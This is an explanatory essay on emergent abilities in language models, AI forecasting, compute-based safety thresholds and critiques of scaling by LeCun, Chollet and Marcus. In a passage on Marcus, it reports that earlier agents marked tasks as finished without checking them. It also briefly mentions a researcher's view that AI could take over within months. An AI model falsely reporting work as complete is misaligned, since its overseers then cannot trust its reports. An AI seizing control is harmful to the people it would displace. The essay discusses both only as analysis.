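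The AI Futures Project's own model then erred in the opposite direction. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. If METR's estimate is right, the model seriously underestimated how fast AI research would accelerate. But new tools, staff and training methods all contribute to the pace of a whole research programme, so this error doesn't show that a larger model gained an ability its smaller versions lacked.

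### Abilities without warning

A date for AGI matters partly because people need time to prepare, and emergence could deprive them of that time even if it doesn't make AGI come sooner. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) made this argument before the word "emergent" became common in the field. Scaling laws make investing in a larger model less risky, but they don't show which abilities it will have, and small models may not reveal the harms that large ones can cause. Companies therefore have good reason to build models whose effects they can't foresee.

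The paper compares this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. For example, as Google's models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size. A similar rise in the ability to hack computer systems would leave little time for defence. CSET says that the ability to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities, for example, would be harder to handle if it came suddenly.

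Ganguli and colleagues also showed that a harmful ability can go unnoticed even if it improves gradually. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked which of them would commit another crime. Nobody had built the models for this, and the researchers thought nobody should use them for it. Accuracy rose with model size until the largest, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in the county. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS. This bias also grew with scale, and both it and the ability would have surprised a developer because nobody had tested for them.

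A year later, on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It described the pause as a step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The letter called for developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

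The signatories' case rested only partly on emergence. They also feared propaganda, job losses and the loss of human control, all of which could follow from abilities that grew gradually. But unpredictability explains why they wanted a pause before larger training runs rather than tests afterwards. If small models showed no sign of the abilities that larger ones would have, developers would need to have safeguards ready before they knew what to guard against.

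Six weeks after the letter, Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quoted Rylan Schaeffer, who had reached the opposite conclusion. His research had traced some jumps to the choice of metric. He said AGI might still have huge consequences, but "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

That was too optimistic, because a smooth metric gives warning only if someone thought to track it, and even then a forecast can fail, as Schaeffer's later work on multiple-choice scores showed. Unexpected abilities also remain a practical concern. In December 2026, after US agencies and large technology companies had issued statements on recent advances in cryptography, Zvi warned in *AI #197* that AI would keep gaining abilities nobody had considered. The details were still unclear when he wrote.

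### Testing at set increases in compute

If abilities can appear at any scale, developers can at least commit to testing for them at regular intervals. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months, since post-training and better tools can add abilities without a new model. The October 2024 revision kept the fourfold threshold for full assessments but lengthened the interval for post-training and tool improvements to six months.

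With effective compute growing fivefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about ten months. An ability that appeared at a random time between tests would go unnoticed for five months on average if compute growth were the only trigger for testing. The three-month rule would cut that to about six weeks. Testers following either rule can find a sudden ability soon after it appears, but only if they think to look for it.

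The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a fixed threshold instead. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30 times as much as GPT-3. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks it finds. The Commission can also apply these duties to models below the threshold. A fixed threshold is easy to check before training begins and helps regulators decide which models to scrutinize. But nobody has shown that dangerous abilities start at this one, so it doesn't predict what a model can do.

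Any rule based on raw compute also becomes weaker as training methods improve, because a newer model below the rule's threshold can match an older model above it. The AI Futures Project calls the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught". In December 2026, according to Zvi, OpenAI proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models instead, to help pace development. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9, as if the model were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

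Measuring perplexity would account for better algorithms, which also lower the loss, but regulators would have to keep the test text and tokenization fixed for the numbers to be comparable. Even then, perplexity would miss abilities that come from reinforcement learning, tools or longer reasoning, which have produced some of the largest recent gains.

### When smooth progress leaves too little time

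Gradual progress is no guarantee of adequate warning. Suppose that some danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person H* hours, that it can now manage tasks of H hours, and that this length doubles every d months. The warning time is

$$W = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H}\right).$$

Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can manage 40-hour tasks, its limit today is 5 hours, and that limit doubles every four months. People then have a year to prepare. If an effective safeguard takes 18 months to build, they are already too late, even though progress is smooth and everyone can see it. They would have had to start when AI could manage tasks of less than two hours, long before the danger was obvious. If progress were 1.7 times as fast, the year would shrink to seven months.

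The most urgent recent calls for a pause rely on reasoning of this kind. Lifland and colleagues want a pause or a substantial slowdown because they expect companies to automate AI research before they know how to make such systems safe, and because China could probably steal the training methods. They get their dates by extrapolating trends, and their argument doesn't require any ability to appear without warning. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, also expects very rapid progress, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

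Whether abilities arrive suddenly affects which precautions work. If abilities improve smoothly and are measured well, developers can agree in advance to stop at a level safely below the danger, provided they leave enough time to respond. If abilities jump unpredictably, developers may have no such level to observe, so safeguards have to be in place before training starts. The threshold calculation's forecast is wide, so planning around a single date is also risky. Zvi advises against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and equally against plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

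## If emergence is illusory: whether the way AI is built should change

If emergence is illusory, whether developers should change how they build AI depends on which part is illusory. If only the suddenness is illusory, the models really have the abilities and gained them gradually, which is a point in the current method's favor. If the abilities themselves are illusory, because the models succeed through recall or some other shortcut, more of the same training may never produce the abilities developers want.

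### Gradual abilities and the case for scaling

Take an invented task with answers ten tokens long, and suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute halves the loss per token. The exact-match scores are then:

| Training compute, relative to the first model | Loss per token | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 61% |

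A developer who has trained only the first two models and looks only at exact match sees almost no progress for the money spent. But the loss has already halved, and two more halvings would bring the exact match score to 37%. Learning that the coming jump is an illusion therefore gives the developer a reason to continue, because a gradual trend can be extended, while a real jump might never come.

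The trend could still end, and steady progress can require too much compute. The last model in the table used 10,000 times as much compute as the first, but that would be an equally strong objection if the score had jumped.

Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2023 rescoring study, did not call for a new approach either. "With bigger models, you get better performance," he told Stanford HAI, adding that he saw no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. He also said that people should be able to see AGI coming, which assumes that performance improves with scale regularly enough to extrapolate. Such regular improvement gives developers little reason to give up scaling.

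### The House letter

Some politicians drew a much stronger conclusion from the same research. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the US House Science Committee, three from each party, called claims of emergent capabilities and of "sparks" of AGI "debunked" in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that was setting up an AI Safety Institute. They complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and that too few outside experts had criticised them. According to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from the office of Valerie Foushee, one of the six, they wanted NIST to award research money transparently and on scientific merit.

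The Stanford researchers questioned only some of the reported jumps, and they did not test GPT-4, the model that Microsoft's researchers credited with "sparks" of AGI. Rescoring could not have refuted that claim anyway, because it concerned how much GPT-4 could do, not how suddenly it had gained those abilities. There were good reasons to doubt "Sparks" that were unrelated to the statistics of emergence.

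The committee's request for careful research does not depend on the claim that emergence has been "debunked". Its leaders expected that developing good evaluations "could itself take years". If dangerous abilities grow gradually, that is a reason to start this work early, while there is still a trend to measure.

### Abilities narrower than they look

GPT-3's arithmetic shows how an ability can be partly illusory. To check whether the model was recalling sums from its training text, its developers searched that text for 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 subtractions, each written in two ways. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that they found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. The search would have missed sums laid out differently, such as in a table. But GPT-3 also often failed to carry a one, which suggests calculation more than recall.

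GPT-3 had still learned much less than addition. It got 80% of three-digit sums right. If it had made independent errors at a constant rate per digit, it would have got about 75% of four-digit sums and 69% of five-digit sums right, but it got about 25% and 10%. A person who could add would not get so much worse when the numbers got slightly longer.

The case for a different approach is somewhat persuasive here, since larger models trained the same way might only extend the range of lengths they can handle. But the change needed may be small. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions. This helped models with as few as 40 million parameters, less than 1/4,000 of GPT-3's size.

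In *AI scaling myths* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more general reason for doubt. Scaling laws describe how well models predict text, but users care about abilities, and no empirical regularity guarantees that larger models will keep gaining new ones. They are right. The successful forecasts of individual scores don't provide that guarantee, because each covers a task that someone chose beforehand. But the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that the gains will stop. Rival approaches have no guarantee either, and most have a much shorter track record.

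### LeCun: predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks that language models don't understand the physical world. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025). He also complains that almost none of today's agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, can predict what their actions will do (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

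He would build a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state s and an action a:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

A system with such a model can plan by predicting the results of actions before taking them. A robot that has to move a cup might compare a push of 5 centimetres with one of 20, predict that the longer push would send the cup off the table, and choose the shorter one.

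The difficulty is that most details of the world are unpredictable. A network that had to predict every pixel of a video would waste effort on the fluttering of leaves. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing what he calls a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which, as Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) explains, builds an internal representation of its surroundings. An encoder E condenses each observation x into a summary, and a predictor g learns to get from the present summary to the next one. Training reduces the error

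$$\lVert g(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

The summary can omit the leaves. But if the encoder gave every scene the same summary, the predictions would be perfect but useless, because the summary would contain no information about the scene. The designers have to add something that prevents this.

LeCun's evidence is the contrast between what AI does well and what it does badly. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he grants that language models excel at code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but points out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can. He repeated the argument in November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. When Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves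 everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that other users answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry customers.

The contrast is good evidence that abilities are uneven, but it doesn't show that training on text is the cause. LeCun himself notes that carmakers have billions of hours of driving data, so a shortage of data about the physical world cannot be the whole explanation. His complaint about agents is also too sweeping. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games by acting in them, and it could hardly have played them efficiently without predicting the effects of its moves. However, a kitchen lacks the fixed rules and definite goals of those games.

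How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. A system that failed at all physical work could still meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. LeCun is also cautious about his own programme, telling the audience at Brown that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from his circle show current models to be brittle. The same tests would support JEPA only if a JEPA system did well where those models fail.

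### Chollet: working out a new rule

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, wants systems that adapt to problems they have never met. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Pretraining is the stage where a model learns to predict text, and by generalization he means inferring rules, exploring unfamiliar environments and learning new skills efficiently. He argues in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* that the field's focus on size blurred the line between memorised skills and general intelligence.

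He has long favoured program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains the examples it has seen. For an ARC puzzle, which shows a few coloured grids before and after some transformation, the search could go as follows:

1. The designer supplies basic operations, such as rotating a grid, mirroring it or changing a colour.
2. The computer combines them into candidate programs and runs each one on the "before" grids.
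3. It keeps the shortest program that reproduces every "after" grid, and applies it to the test grid.

Such a program encodes a rule, so it works equally well on grids nobody has seen. The drawback is that the search grows quickly with the length of the program. With 20 operations, there are 160,000 possible four-step programs and nearly 26 billion eight-step ones. A neural network can help by guessing which operations to try first. Chollet's company, Ndea, has a more radical aim, which it describes as "an alternative to Deep Learning itself".

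A small experiment suggests that search can solve some puzzles without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a purely symbolic program that solves 13% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second edition of the test. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds of processor time and costs $0.000035. They report that combining the program with a neural solver scored about 32% on a contest leaderboard, better than either system alone. The work is self-published, and designers can inspect public puzzles while they build a solver. Case and Danger don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

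Chollet's scepticism has sometimes led him to forecast poorly. When the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him whether an 80% score on ARC within a year would put language models on track to AGI, he doubted that they would reach that score. By January 2025, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, he was explaining that solving the original puzzles showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but revealed little about how close a system was to human level. The distinction is fair, since passing a test can be necessary without being sufficient. But a critic who decides after each success that the test was too simple should say in advance which result would change his mind.

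His claim that pretraining on text prediction alone had stopped producing the ability to adapt may still be true. The success of current systems on ARC contradicts the view that systems built on language models cannot adapt, but those systems also go through reinforcement learning and reason at length before answering.

### Marcus: rules around a neural network

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with the other main tradition in AI, in which programmers write explicit symbols and rules. He calls the combination neurosymbolic AI and now says the industry has quietly adopted it.

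Marcus's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On 31 March 2026 the company accidentally published the source code of its harness, the software around the model. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026). In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus points to one file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, where the program follows fixed if-then rules. He concludes that Claude Code owes its quality to combining a model with such rules, not to scaling. He considers this only a beginning and still wants systems with explicit knowledge, reasoning and world models.

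Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action, the program carries it out, and the cycle repeats. But the amount of infrastructure code is a poor measure of how much it contributes to the system's ability. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, explains that the expert systems of the 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. In today's agents, the model supplies that knowledge, and the harness manages permissions, tools and memory without any knowledge of the subject. These agents do combine the two traditions, but the rules contribute much less to their reasoning than Marcus implies.

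The columnist's experience also partly supports Marcus. Until 2025, he writes, a model running unsupervised for ten steps would stray from its task. It marked tasks as finished without checking them and lost information from the middle of long jobs. Rules outside the model corrected some of these faults.

Researchers can separate the contributions of the model and the software by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 allow part of this comparison. Both used the same model, so the gain with OpenAI's adapted harness came from the software. But the harness cannot explain the steep rise since March in the best score under standard conditions. That rise does not prove that scale was responsible either, because Astra's training also differed from the earlier leader's in other ways.

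Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the opposite view. In a February 2026 interview, Infobae reports, he restated his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training. The two men may disagree less than they seem to, because good rules can make a given model much more useful even though computing power and data explain most of the difference between one model and the next.

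### What developers have already changed

Leading developers no longer rely on larger text predictors alone. In reasoning training, a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Developers also give models tools, such as a calculator or a program that runs code, so that a model can look up a fact or test its own work. A third change is test-time computation, which means more calculation per question after training.

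More computation at test time can make an unreliable ability reliable, but it can also make a common mistake more frequent. The simplest method is to have a model attempt a question many times and take its most common answer. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over a dozen wrong answers. With 25 attempts, its most common answer will be right about 99% of the time. But if all its mistakes are the same wrong answer, this method lowers its success rate to 15%.

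These methods have not replaced scale, and some originally depended on it. In experiments collected by Wei and colleagues, asking a model to reason step by step beat asking for the answer directly only once models reached about 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 100 billion parameters. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse. Another team soon got instruction tuning to help smaller models of a different design, so these thresholds were not fixed. Still, a developer who had given up on large models in 2021 would have had trouble discovering that step-by-step reasoning worked.

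### The Word in Context case

Sceptics have previously blamed an architecture for a failure that later disappeared. Word in Context (WiC) is a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and guessing scores 50%. For example, the correct answer is no for "bank" in "They sat on the bank of the river" and "She took the money to the bank".

GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test set, even with 32 worked examples in the prompt. Its developers tried several ways of phrasing the question, and none worked well. GPT-3 was also weak at other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, and the developers suspected its design. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so when it processes "bank" in the first sentence it has not yet reached "river". A bidirectional model uses the words on both sides. The developers suggested training one as large as GPT-3, and also said that training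 GPT-3 to predict the next token might be a cause of the weakness.

A much larger left-to-right model then made little progress. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) compares the two on WiC's development set, a separate set of 638 questions:

| Model | Parameters | One worked example | Several worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 48.6% | 55.3% |
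| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 51.3% | 58.5% |

Given one example, the larger model answered 327 questions correctly, only 8 more than the average from guessing. Someone who stopped at that result could reasonably have concluded that the design was at fault.

But Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance with one example. Wei and colleagues report that the 62-billion-parameter version did not, and that Google made none of the major changes GPT-3's developers had suggested. PaLM used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which works out to about 770 billion tokens of text for PaLM and 300 billion for GPT-3. PaLM had only slightly more parameters than Megatron-Turing NLG, so the amount or quality of its training text may have mattered as much as its size.

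The case is good evidence that failure at one scale doesn't prove a design incapable. It doesn't show that the suggested redesign would have failed, because the comparison didn't include a similar bidirectional model at GPT-3's scale. BERT-Large, a bidirectional model with about 340 million parameters, had already scored 69.6% on the test set. But it had learned from thousands of labelled WiC questions, whereas GPT-3 saw 32, so BERT-Large's advantage may have come from that training rather than its design. Scaling was enough to beat chance on WiC, though it may have been a very expensive way to do so.

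One success is also weak evidence of how often scaling overcomes such failures. Wei and colleagues chose WiC as an example after the result was known. In the same paper, they mention dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which neither the largest GPT-3 model nor the largest PaLM model scored better than chance.

### Evidence that would justify a change

A plateau on new problems would be much stronger evidence against scaling than any single failure. Researchers could look for one by giving a transfer test to models of increasing size. If success on the new problems stayed flat over a hundredfold increase in compute while the loss on ordinary text kept falling, better text prediction would no longer be improving the models' ability to solve them.

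Nobody has published such a result for the strongest models. Chollet's claim of a plateau concerns pretraining alone, so the steep rise in finished systems' scores on ARC-AGI-3 neither confirms nor refutes it. The closest thing to a plateau is in long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the design is a plausible cause, since a model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. The case for a new method is stronger for memory than for the mathematics or puzzles on which scores keep rising.

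A rival could also deserve to win without any plateau, if it improved faster. In this invented comparison, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate by a fifth for the current method and by two fifths for the alternative:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Error, current method | Error, alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 49% | 80% |
| 10²¹ | 39% | 48% |
| 10²² | 31% | 29% |
| 10²³ | 25% | 17% |
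| 10²⁴ | 20% | 10% |

A laboratory that compared the two approaches only at 10²⁰ FLOP would abandon the better one. Advocates of world models or program synthesis therefore need results at several scales, as language model developers did.

Such tests take money, and most of the industry's funding goes elsewhere. LeCun says that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into an industry that counts on language models reaching human-level intelligence, while AMI Labs has raised just over one billion. Chollet once said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", though nobody can check that figure. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models. Even so, a developer who expects scaling to succeed could test the alternatives at several scales for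 a small share of the cost of the next large training run.
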